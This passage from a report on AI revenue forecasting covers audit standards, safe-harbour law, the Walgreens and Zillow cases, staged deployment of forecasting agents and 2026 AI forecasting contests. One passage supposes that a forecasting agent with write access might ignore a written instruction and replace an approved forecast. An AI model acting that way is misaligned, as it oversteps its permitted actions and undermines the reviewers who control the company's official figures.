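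The officers have personal reasons to take care. If misconduct leads the company to restate its accounts, both must repay any bonus they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out, even if someone else committed the misconduct. A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1350, requires both officers to sign another written statement with each report that contains financial statements, and makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false one.

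### When a review counts as a control

Larger listed companies also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls over financial reporting. A manager's review of a forecast can be one of those controls, but according to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), checking that someone signed off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works.

The auditor first looks at precision, which is whether the review could detect an error big enough to matter. A review by product line is usually more precise than a review of the company total, and a lower threshold for investigating differences makes a review more precise. The auditor also considers whether the reviewer has the competence and authority to do the job, whether the review happens often enough, and whether the data are complete and accurate. Then the auditor picks some past reviews and examines what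 the reviewer investigated, concluded and corrected.

Here is how that might apply to the instrument maker's goodwill forecast. The examples are invented.

| What the auditor examines | Weak review | Stronger review |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Total cash flow | Cash flow by product line |
| Criteria for investigation | Anything that looks odd | Any difference above $100,000 |
| Data | The agent's summary | A report that finance has matched to the ledger |
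| Evidence of the work | A signature and a date | Differences found, documents opened, conclusions and corrections |

The limit has to be much lower than the company's $2 million threshold for hiring decisions. With the discount and growth rates above, each extra dollar of annual cash flow adds $12.50 to fair value, so a $400,000 error in annual cash flow would change fair value by $5 million.

A good accuracy record can't replace this evidence. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing internal controls, says a material weakness may exist even when the accounts are not materially wrong. The practice alert likewise tells auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors. So a company whose forecasting model has been right for three years could still fail the test if nobody can show how they would have caught a mistake.

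Forecasts can also serve as the benchmark in a review. The practice alert gives the example of managers who compare actual expenses with a forecast each month and investigate large differences. An AI forecast could weaken that check if the model is trained on the same faulty records. If the ledger counts a distributor's orders twice every month, a model trained on the ledger will include the double count in its forecast, and the actual figures will seem normal.

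Auditors have little official guidance on AI in this area. In November 2025 Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said the regulator had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). A year later, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed staff guidance on companies' use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting as planned but not yet issued.

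In October, the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, published a practice aid that advises auditors to find out early whether a company relies on AI directly in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An FP&A forecast that accountants later use for goodwill fits the indirect case. Until more detailed advice on judging evidence from AI comes out, auditors have to apply rules written for human reviewers and ordinary software.

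### Guidance and the safe harbour

Companies choose whether to give guidance, but any guidance they give must not mislead investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires listed companies to maintain disclosure controls. These are procedures for recording and reporting the information they must disclose, and for getting it to the executives who decide what to publish. The controls formally cover reports to the SEC, but many companies put guidance through the same process. If a company uses an AI forecast, the process should show the people approving guidance the latest approved forecast and tell them about any large unresolved disagreement.

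Because honest forecasts often turn out wrong, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements in 1995. Under the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 78u–5*, a company is not liable to private investors for such a statement if any one of these conditions holds:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about the important factors that could make actual results differ materially.
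- The statement was immaterial.
- The investors fail to prove actual knowledge. For a company's statement, they must show that an executive officer made or approved it knowing that it was false or misleading.

On an earnings call, the speaker can meet the first condition by saying that the forecast is forward-looking and that actual results might differ materially, and by telling listeners where to find a written list of the risks.

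The safe harbour doesn't cover forecasts inside financial statements, so it wouldn't protect the assumptions in a goodwill note. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering or a tender offer, and generally statements by companies that issue penny stock. A company can lose the protection for three years after a government order to stop violating the antifraud laws, unless the SEC makes an exception.

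Courts disagree about how far warnings protect a company whose executives know a forecast is false. The safe harbour's conditions are alternatives, so a literal reading suggests that good warnings are enough. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes a 1999 appeals court decision, *Harris v. Ivax*, that protected statements in press releases as long as sufficient warnings accompanied them. But in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), another appeals court refused to dismiss a case before the investors had seen internal documents, because it couldn't yet tell whether Baxter had warned of the risks the company considered most important. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that the decision made many people fear public companies could no longer use the safe harbour.

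*Asher* matters for AI forecasts because the review package lists the main drivers and known gaps. If four unsigned deals top that list and the published warnings mention only the economy and exchange rates, investors can readily argue that the warnings weren't meaningful.

### Walgreens and the forecasts it didn't share

The best-documented case of a company issuing guidance above its internal forecast is that of the drugstore chain Walgreens, though the case did not involve AI. In 2012, Walgreens set a public goal of $9.0–9.5 billion in adjusted operating income for 2016. The SEC's *In the Matter of Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc* (2018) compares the company's internal forecasts with what it then told investors.

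| Earnings call | Internal forecast for 2016 | What investors heard |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | $8.6 billion | Goal reaffirmed |
| October 2013 | $8.7 billion | Goal reaffirmed |
| December 2013 | $8.4 billion | Results "tracking a bit below" the growth needed |
| March 2014 | $8.4 billion | Nearly the same warning |
| June 2014 | $7.2–7.5 billion | Goal withdrawn |

Even the October forecast was optimistic, because it included $500 million that Walgreens had originally held back for unexpected problems. In August 2014 the company announced a new goal that implied about $7.2 billion, and its shares fell 14.3% in a day.

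The SEC found that Walgreens misled investors by repeating the goal without adequately disclosing that the risk of missing it had grown. It did not say that the goal was false in 2012. The safe harbour covers only private lawsuits, and the SEC needed to show only negligence under the law it used. Walgreens paid $34.5 million, and its chief executive and CFO paid $160,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings.

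Walgreens had several sensible safeguards. FP&A warned management of a "substantial shortfall", the board saw the lower forecasts, and finance, legal and internal audit staff helped approve disclosures. Management had also given the board a list of opportunities that might close the gap. None of this stopped Walgreens from giving investors the old figure.

### Guidance based on the sales commit

Suppose the packaging company is listed. In mid-November, before anyone reconciles its two figures, it tells investors to expect revenue of $200–206 million for October through December. It bases the range on the sales commit of $203 million, while its own AI forecast on file is $188 million.

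Companies usually leave a margin in their guidance, so this is an unusual risk. Revenue then comes in at $191 million, the shares fall and investors sue.

The stored forecast could prove that the lower figure existed before the announcement, and access records could show whether the CFO received it. The forecast's range could be even more damaging. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $6 million, the forecast implied only about a 2% chance that the company would reach even $200 million.

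The record alone couldn't prove that anyone lied. The CFO may have known about the $188 million forecast and honestly thought it was wrong, which it was, because it left out a signed $6 million order. Nor does the $191 million result prove that the AI's reasoning was right. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in a share-offering document, the Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't misleading just because the company knows a contrary fact. It can be misleading if it leaves out facts about the company's knowledge or inquiry that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion.

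If no executive ever opened the AI forecast, investors would find it hard to prove actual knowledge. Executives would still have reason to look, because ignorance would be a poor defence to an SEC claim of negligence, and it would raise the question of why the company's disclosure process let them approve guidance without seeing its own forecast.

Reasons that the CFO records before the announcement can change the position considerably.

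| What the company's file contains | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| The $188 million forecast and no explanation | Investors can argue that executives ignored it |
| Correction of the missing order, plus customers' evidence that the four disputed deals will close | Supports an honest belief in a figure near $200 million |
| A message asking staff to keep the AI forecast out of the CFO's papers | Suggests that people knew it mattered |
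| An explanation written after the shares fell | Carries little weight |

But a record can also hurt the company. After reconciling the figures, the packaging company's CFO authorised a forecast of $194 million. If the company then repeated its guidance of $200–206 million, the $194 million forecast would be stronger evidence against the company than the original $188 million, because a named executive had adopted it as the company's best estimate. The CFO would need to lower the guidance or have strong new evidence for keeping it. The safe harbour itself does not require the company to update old guidance, but repeating that guidance is a new statement, as in the Walgreens case.

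Agents also create a problem by producing so many forecasts. If 20 exploratory runs scatter around $194 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, the lowest will typically be about $186.5 million, and an opposing lawyer can cite that one. The company should label exploratory runs and keep the version that went to reviewers separate. Once it expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant evidence and shouldn't delete inconvenient runs.

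### Sales pipelines and algorithms in court

Statements about the present get less protection than forecasts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Glazer Capital Mgmt., L.P. v. Forescout Techs., Inc.* (2023), investors sued a cybersecurity company that had blamed missed results on delayed deals while praising its sales pipeline. Pomerantz, the investors' law firm, says the company forecast 24% revenue growth although, according to a confidential witness, many of its "committed" deals had only a 50% chance of closing. Midpage, a legal research service, says the investors relied on about 20 confidential witnesses and cited executives' access to internal forecasting tools.

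The appeals court revived the claims over four statements about the pipeline, which it held were not forward-looking and so fell outside the safe harbour. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that the statements reflected business judgements about the timing of deals and weren't verifiably false. The court decided only that the investors had alleged enough for the claims to continue. Still, the ruling suggests that a company is safer saying "we expect $203 million" than "we have $203 million of committed deals" if "committed" includes deals that are as likely as not to fail.

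No case found so far concerns an AI revenue forecast that contradicted guidance. The closest is *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Zillow, the property website, used an algorithm to help set its offers for houses it planned to resell. According to a 2024 order in the case, investors allege that Zillow fell behind its competitors and began a programme called "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster. Purchasing managers then raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%.

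The investors say Zillow misrepresented the prospects of its house-flipping business. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reports that an appeals court let them continue as a class in September 2025. In August 2026 Zillow was asking the Supreme Court to review that decision (Zillow, 2026). The ruling concerns whether the investors can sue together, not whether Zillow misled them. But the allegations show how a log of human overrides could become evidence. A company that tells investors its guidance comes from an AI model should be especially careful if executives routinely raise the model's figure.

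### Britain and the EU AI Act

A company listed in the UK may have to disclose inside information sooner than one listed in the US. The UK's Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish it as soon as possible, with limited grounds for delay. If the packaging company were listed in London, an approved forecast well below its public guidance would probably require a profit warning before the quarter ended. An unreviewed AI draft is less likely to be precise enough to count as inside information, but the company would need to check it quickly.

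The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties generally don't apply to corporate forecasting. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and the Act's list doesn't include revenue forecasting. A forecasting system could still count as high-risk if the company also used it to evaluate employees. For example, a tool that scores the reliability of each salesperson's forecasts for their manager to use in a performance review could be high-risk, even though forecasting revenue is not.

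### Legal requirements and choices

For a listed American company, most of the review design described earlier is voluntary.

| Part of the design | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Named primary and secondary reviewers | Choice |
| CFO's approval of an internal forecast | Choice |
| Escalation ladder and materiality threshold for planning | Choice |
| Chief executive's and CFO's certification of annual and quarterly reports | Required |
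| Controls over forecasts that affect the financial statements | Required, but the company designs them |
| Evidence of what a reviewer checked | Needed if the auditor is to rely on the review |
| Disclosure controls | Required |
| Warnings alongside guidance | Choice, but one route into the safe harbour |
| Following COSO's guidance on generative AI | Choice |

A company can give one of these choices legal weight by describing it in public. If it tells investors that two people review every AI forecast before release, that statement has to be true even when a reviewer is away at the end of a quarter.

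## The CFO's decision to deploy, limit or stop a forecasting system

When the instrument maker's CFO authorised $96 million on 29 June, the approval covered one figure for one quarter. Allowing the company to use the system behind that figure is a separate decision that affects every forecast the system makes until someone reverses the decision. Deployment authority is the power to decide whether, where and how independently a company uses a forecasting system, and to stop its use.

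The CFO may be able to safely authorise a forecast from a poor system if reviewers have corrected it thoroughly, and may need to reject a draft even from a system with an excellent record. A CFO who only signs individual forecasts may never ask why reviewers keep correcting the same fault. The stages, tests and limits below are illustrative, not a published standard.

### What the decision covers

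The CFO should put the decision in writing before anyone relies on the system. The instrument maker's might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Quarterly revenue forecasts for hiring, spending and board plans |
| Business units | 28 of 30 regions; two recently acquired ones stay out |
| Permitted data | Ledger, sales pipeline, service contracts |
| Permitted actions | Run approved models and propose changes; no access to edit or send an approved forecast |
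| Reviewers | A named FP&A manager and the vice-president of finance, each with a deputy |
| Thresholds | $2 million for the company, $200,000 for a region |
| Who may stop it | Either reviewer, the CFO or the head of technology, immediately and alone |
| Expiry | 12 months, unless the CFO renews it |

The purpose matters because an accurate model can still do harm when people use it for something else. The Federal Reserve makes this point in its guidance on bank models and suggests further analysis before extending a model to a new use. For example, if the instrument maker began basing bonuses for salespeople on the forecast, the salespeople would have a new reason to distort the pipeline data behind it.

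Permitted actions matter more for agents than for statistical models. These models only return numbers, but an agent that can write to the planning system could replace an approved forecast. The company should block this through the agent's account permissions, because an agent might not always follow a written instruction.

### From shadow running to release without review

A system can gain independence in stages, and different parts of the business can be at different stages. A company might already use the system's forecast as the baseline for steady service contracts while the system is still in shadow running for a new product line.

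| Stage | How people use the forecast | Tests for moving up | Events that send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow running | Nobody uses it for decisions | Two quarters of complete forecasts that match the ledger; regional errors no larger than the analysts' | A failed test extends the stage |
| 2. Advice | Analysts see it beside their own forecast, which stays official | Four more quarters; smaller errors than the analysts' across regions; no clear bias in the total | Error above the limit, changed version, shift in the business |
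| 3. Default baseline | Both reviewers check it before release | For low-stakes lines only: 300 forecasts in a row without a material error | The same three events, or reviewers who miss too many planted errors |
| 4. Release without review | Low-stakes lines only, with automatic checks and a 5% sample | None | The same three events, or one material error in the sample |

In shadow running, the system and the analysts each freeze a forecast from data with the same cut-off, and finance later compares both with actual revenue. Microsoft ran Commercial Predict alongside its old process in a similar way. The analysts shouldn't see the system's figures during this stage, because they may move their own forecasts closer to the system's. The system can leave shadow running on fairly weak evidence, since the analysts' forecast remains official in the next stage.

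Making the system's forecast the default baseline is a bigger step than it looks, because once analysts stop making their own forecasts, the company has nothing to compare the system's with and eventually loses the skill to take over. To preserve both, it could ask analysts to forecast six regions by hand each quarter, before they see the system's figures, and choose different regions each time.

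In the last stage, the company releases forecasts without reviewing them first. This suits weekly orders of common parts, which the company can cancel. Finding no material errors in 300 forecasts would support a claim that at most about 1% contain one. The company-wide forecast should never reach this stage.

An error limit has to allow for large misses that happen by chance. If the system's quarterly errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, close to what the instrument maker's range implies, it would miss by more than 10% about once every five and a half years. A 10% limit would therefore cause few false alarms. But if the standard deviation doubled, it would take about three quarters on average for an error to exceed the limit. Monthly checks by region can give an earlier warning.

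When the system's version changes, finance can run the old and new versions on the same frozen data from past quarters. If the totals differ by less than $2 million and no region differs by more than $200,000, the new version can stay at the old version's deployment stage. Otherwise it returns to shadow running. A company that rents its agent's language model from a vendor also needs notice of changes, because it may not be able to return to a version the vendor has withdrawn.

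The CFO should restrict the system again when the business changes, before any errors appear. If the instrument maker buys a distributor or starts selling by subscription, the system goes back to advice or shadow running in the affected regions and continues as before in the others.

Someone also has to decide in advance what will replace a stopped system. The last approved forecast can stay in use for a few days while analysts prepare a new one, starting from the same quarter of the previous year and adjusting for known orders. An annual rehearsal would show whether they can still do this in time.

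### Why eight good quarters are weak evidence

Suppose the system comes closer to actual revenue than the analysts do 65% of the time. The CFO wants it to beat them often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Over four quarters, it would have to beat them in all four, which a system no better than the analysts would do about 6% of the time. Over eight quarters, it would have to beat them in at least seven, which such a system would do 3.5% of the time. The better system has only an 18% chance of passing the four-quarter test and a 17% chance of passing the eight-quarter test.

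Average errors are no more reliable. If the system's errors have a standard deviation of 5%, its long-run MAPE is about 4%, but its average over four quarters will fall between 2.5% and 5.5% only about two-thirds of the time. A rule that promotes any system with a four-quarter MAPE below 4% would promote this one about half the time.

Testing by region adds evidence, though less than the number of regions suggests, because the same event can affect many of them. Let q be the number of quarters, k the number of regions and r the correlation between regions' results in the same quarter:

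equivalent independent comparisons = q × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table assumes 30 regions, a correlation of 0.1 and a system that wins 65% of comparisons at either level.

| Evidence | Equivalent independent comparisons | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Company total, 4 quarters | 4 | 18% |
| Company total, 8 quarters | 8 | 17% |
| 30 regions, 4 quarters | About 31 | About 45% |
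| 30 regions, 8 quarters | About 62 | About 75% |

If the correlation were 0.3, four quarters of regional results would provide only about as much evidence as 12 independent comparisons. Dividing the business into more regions helps only up to a limit, which is 40 independent comparisons for four quarters at a correlation of 0.1. Product-level results can add evidence, but finance shouldn't count the same revenue once by region and again by product.

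A system can also be more accurate in most regions and still produce a less accurate total if its regional errors are mostly in the same direction. The test for company-wide use therefore needs a separate check for bias in the total.

Replaying past quarters is faster than waiting for new ones. The replay must use the sales records as they stood at the time, because salespeople later overwrite closing dates and amounts. An agent's language model may have been trained on the company's published results, so its replay should cover only quarters whose results came out after the training data ended.

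### Independent validation in banks

American banks have a longer history of testing models before relying on them. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance is not binding and is written mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

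The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank has to design its own controls for agents. In April the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds of AI.

Validation means testing whether a model performs as expected and finding out where it fails. The guidance divides it into three parts, which an ordinary company can borrow:

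- Conceptual soundness covers the design and its assumptions. At the instrument maker, a validator might ask why the model applies one closing rate to both a $50,000 order and a $5 million one.
- Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with results. The validator checks errors and bias by region, and whether the 80% ranges contain about eight results in ten.
- Ongoing monitoring looks for changes in products, customers, data or markets that could make an approved model unreliable.

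The validator should not have built or chosen the system. In a bank, the validator may be a specialist team, while a smaller company could use an analyst from another department or an outside firm. Under the guidance, internal audit's job is to judge whether the validation was rigorous without repeating it.

Companies that buy forecasting software can also follow the Federal Reserve's advice to banks on vendor models. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to understand a model's design and track its results, even if the vendor refuses to share its code or data. The instrument maker could ask for the vendor's test results, then run its own test on past quarters.

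An agent needs at least one test that the guidance doesn't include. The validator could run the agent ten times on the same data. If the forecasts range from $94 million to $99 million, the agent's choices alone can move the forecast by more than the company's $2 million threshold, so the agent isn't ready to supply the baseline.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow cut back human checks on an algorithm's figures at Zillow Offers, its failed home-buying business. The algorithm priced houses rather than forecasting company revenue, and the people involved still dispute what went wrong.

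Zillow started buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, it at first hired local estate agents to price each house and compared their figures with the algorithm's, and another team in Seattle checked the offers. Under Rich Barton, who returned as chief executive in 2019, Zillow scaled back both checks to make offers faster. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate, its published estimate of a house's value, as the first cash offer in some markets. Investors who later sued say this removed the pricing expert from that step, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary of their claims.

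People were still involved in the process. Zillow inspected houses before making its final offers, and an anonymous source cited in The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* (2021) said that pricing specialists helped resolve discrepancies.

The evidence of the algorithm's accuracy was weaker than it sounded. That February, Zillow's chief analytics officer said that houses whose owners turned down its offers sold for within 1% of the offer. But owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so Zillow would tend to buy more of the houses it had overvalued. Bloomberg Businessweek put the Zestimate's median error at 2% for houses listed for sale and 6.9% for unlisted houses. Zillow aimed for an average return on each house within two percentage points of zero, which left little room for errors of that size.

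In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had predicted. Its offers were too low, so it earned more per house than planned but bought too few. It responded with Project Ketchup, a programme to buy houses faster. Zillow added automatic price increases to its system, and these routinely overrode the decisions of the analysts who checked prices, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on current and former employees.

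Investors quote that article and former employees' accounts in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). One analyst could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on, and recalled seeing $75,000 added to a house priced at $800,000. Analysts complained that the add-ons were too large, but the machine-learning team insisted they were correct. Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third.

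That November, Zillow closed the business, saying it could not predict house prices accurately enough. It expected to write down the value of its houses by as much as $569 million, according to a court ruling reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026).

Zillow and its critics explain the add-ons differently. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Zillow Group told the Supreme Court that it adjusted its prices to avoid offering sellers too little, and that the adjustments overshot when price growth slowed in the summer. Employees told Business Insider that managers had pursued growth too eagerly. One of the investors' witnesses linked the add-ons to market share, while another believed they reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days.

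A trial may never settle the question. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, and Zillow's lawyers deny fraud (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

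The case doesn't prove that more human review would have saved the business. Specialists at Redfin, a rival, reviewed every offer by hand, but Redfin also started making more cautious offers in March 2021, and it closed its own home-buying business in 2022. If the employees' accounts are right, Zillow took discretion away from the people pricing individual houses, while managers could still raise offers across whole markets.

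Under rules like those above, the add-on would have counted as a changed version, and a large enough change to return to shadow running. Zillow would have calculated the higher offers without making them, then compared them with its houses' later sale prices. It typically resold a house after about 50 days that March, so it could have had results within a quarter. A limit on accepted offers might also have helped. According to Inman (2021), which summarised Business Insider's report, one employee in southern California said that "no one pumped the brakes" when Zillow was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50–60%.

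### Approving assumptions as well as forecasts

The add-on was part of the system's design, so analysts who checked individual prices couldn't control it. This fits Gartner's argument in *CFO Accountability Is Moving Upstream With AI Forecasting* that as AI takes over more of the forecast, the main risk moves from visible errors in the output to the assumptions and inputs behind it. Gartner argues that a CFO's signature is then little evidence of how the forecast will behave when conditions change, so CFOs should concentrate on the system's design, its drivers and its default rules. Gartner sells advice to CFOs and gives no data to support this argument.

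The instrument maker's closing rate shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose the system uses the average rate from the last eight quarters, which has been a steady 40%. A competitor's cheaper product then cuts the rate to 30%. After one quarter the average falls only to 38.75%, so the forecast from $95 million of open deals drops from $38 million to $36.8 million. At the new rate, those deals would bring in $28.5 million. A reviewer might see a small, sensible reduction and approve it. A CFO who had asked before deployment how fast the system reacts to a lower closing rate would have known that the forecast adjusts too slowly.

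But approving assumptions would not have caught the hospital group's postponed order, which was a single fact missing from the data. It would not have caught the agent counting a distributor's orders twice, either. An agent may also choose different methods and data each time it runs, so a CFO can't approve all its assumptions in advance.

Control over assumptions should therefore supplement the review of outputs. This is consistent with Gartner's advice that CFOs do more than "just" review final outputs. Before deployment, the CFO could ask to see the forecast with a closing rate ten points lower, without the largest customer, and with a month of data missing. The primary and secondary reviewers would still check each forecast.

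### Should the CFO hold this authority?

The CFO has the strongest claim to decide whether a forecasting system is deployed, limited or stopped. CFOs know which decisions depend on the forecast, and they already have to certify the controls behind the company's accounts. They can also give reviewers more time or hold back a forecast when sales leaders object. A head of technology may understand the system better but is less likely to know what a $5 million error would do to hiring or a bank loan.

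The first objection is that a CFO may lack the technical knowledge to recognise overfitting or notice that a test used data from after the forecast date, and may depend on the people who built the system to explain its faults. Training helps, but an independent validator who writes in plain language probably helps more.

Pay and pressure are harder to deal with. Some managers told Call and colleagues that employees' pay can depend on how results compare with guidance, and the chief executive usually has a large say in the CFO's pay and future. At Walgreens, finance staff warned of a shortfall, but the company kept giving investors the old goal, and the chief executive and the CFO later paid penalties. The Real Deal reported that Zillow's CFO told analysts, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace." In both cases, the CFO took part in a decision that a more independent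 person might have challenged, though neither case shows that pay drove the decision.

A CFO can also influence the forecast discreetly by choosing which system produces it. Suppose two systems have the same MAPE, but one forecasts 2% too high on average and the other 2% too low. On revenue of $96 million, their forecasts would typically differ by almost $4 million. A CFO whose bonus depends on beating the forecast would gain from the low one, and a CFO under pressure from an ambitious chief executive might prefer the high one. Neither choice would appear in the record as an override.

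The company can limit this by setting the tests before anyone sees the results. The CFO and the head of technology should then both have to sign before a system starts or moves up a stage. The CFO decides on its purpose, thresholds and reviewers, and the head of technology confirms that its data access, version control and fallback work. Either can stop the system alone, but both must agree to restart it. One weakness of this arrangement is that the head of technology may have championed the system and probably reports to the same chief executive as the CFO.

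After the CFO stops the use of a forecasting system, the system should keep running in the background, with its forecasts stored. Otherwise an executive who dislikes a low forecast could shut the system down and leave no evidence that its forecasts were right.

The audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee financial reporting, can watch for conflicts that managers are badly placed to police. Twice a year it could receive the validator's unedited report and a list of the systems in use, showing each one's stage, failed tests and stops. Information alone may not be enough, since Walgreens' board had seen the lower forecasts. The committee meets too rarely to choose models or approve routine changes, but it alone should decide whether a system that failed a test may still advance to the next stage. It should also hear from the validator without the CFO or chief executive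 in the room.

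## Which parts of forecasting still need human judgement

Forecast reviews, escalations and deployment tests all depend on human judgement, which takes time and is often wrong. Finance staff tend to defend it in general terms. After OpenAI's CFO posted on LinkedIn in August about the company's finance team, Estrada found variations on "human accountability remains" or "people still need to use their judgment" in at least seven of the comments. Remarks like these combine four claims:

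- People have information that the system lacks.
- People predict better when conditions change.
- People must choose what to do with a prediction.
- People must answer for it.

Even if AI became better than people at every kind of prediction, someone would still have to decide how much risk the company should take.

### Information that nobody has recorded

A baseline can include private information, such as the hospital group's postponed order or an unannounced price change, once someone records it. This often takes no effort now, because sales teams use software that transcribes their calls, and agents can search emails and messages. If the hospital's buyer had mentioned the delay on a recorded call, an agent could have proposed the $2 million cut that afternoon.

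Some information is still never recorded. A sales manager may visit a customer and notice that half the production line is idle, or hear over dinner that the buyer is looking for another job. People also avoid writing some things down. A salesperson who doubts a deal may not want a manager to read about it, and once the company records every call, people may have their frank conversations elsewhere.

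Other information exists in writing but shouldn't go into a forecasting system. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. In Britain and the EU, people may pass on inside information about a listed company only in the normal course of their duties. Suppose a listed customer tells the packaging company in confidence that it will close two factories. An account manager who copies the news into a system that 40 analysts can search may break that rule, even though the news would improve the forecast. A lawyer's opinion on a dispute with a distributor can also lose its protection from disclosure in court if too many people see it.

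Restricting access to the source doesn't fully protect a secret, because people can infer it from the forecast. If the forecast rises by $9 million overnight and none of the listed drivers has changed, an analyst may guess that the company is about to buy a competitor. Executives can keep a second forecast for the few people working on the acquisition and leave the deal out of the company-wide version until they announce it.

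The research on overrides suggests that people can also misjudge the effect of what they know, so it may help to let the model calculate that effect. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes earlier work on predicting how long surgery will take, which suggested giving the algorithm people's adjustments rather than their own forecasts.

### AI and people in the 2026 forecasting contests

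In public forecasting contests, the best human forecasters have lost most of their lead over AI systems, though people might still be better at turning the same information into a prediction. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AI systems took the top two places, Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

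A good placing in an open contest is fairly weak evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, despite working with an AI forecasting company that enters these contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the Cup, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots.

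| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The figures imply a 95% interval from about 6 points in the bots' favour to about 6.5 in the professionals', so either side could still have a modest advantage, but not a lead like the one in spring 2025. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

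ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a scale on which perfect foresight earns 100 and answering "50%" to every question earns 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
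| General language models | Over 61 |

The institute announced its own conclusion in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the AI systems are answering different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Without a reliable adjustment, the scores are hard to compare, because a forecasting score is only meaningful relative to the difficulty of the questions. As the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

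The results also apply only to the best AI systems. In the spring 2026 Cup, a specialised agent came third, but a general Claude model with a news search came 33rd of the 54 entrants who had answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In Wilson's summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. An ordinary chatbot connected to a company's ledger may therefore forecast less accurately than the top systems.

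### How a company's revenue differs from a contest question

Some contest questions resemble corporate forecasts. One in the spring 2026 series was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. But the contestants worked from public evidence, while Tesla's finance staff could consult its orders and factory schedules.

On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the prices they were given, and none had beaten them after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Nobody runs a betting market on the instrument maker's third-quarter revenue, so its AI system has to forecast it without a market price.

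A company's forecast can also change the result. If the instrument maker lowers its forecast and cuts advertising in response, revenue may fall to match, and the forecast will look accurate. Contestants rarely have that much influence over the events they predict.

AI may be more useful inside a company than the forecasting contests suggest. Professional forecasters compete to be accurate, while sales managers may gain from a forecast that is too high or too low. A system that only matches the professionals could therefore forecast more accurately than the managers, unless it relies on pipeline data they have distorted.

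Managers also ask about the effects of their own decisions, such as what will happen to revenue if they raise prices by 4% in January. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions like this one about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters.

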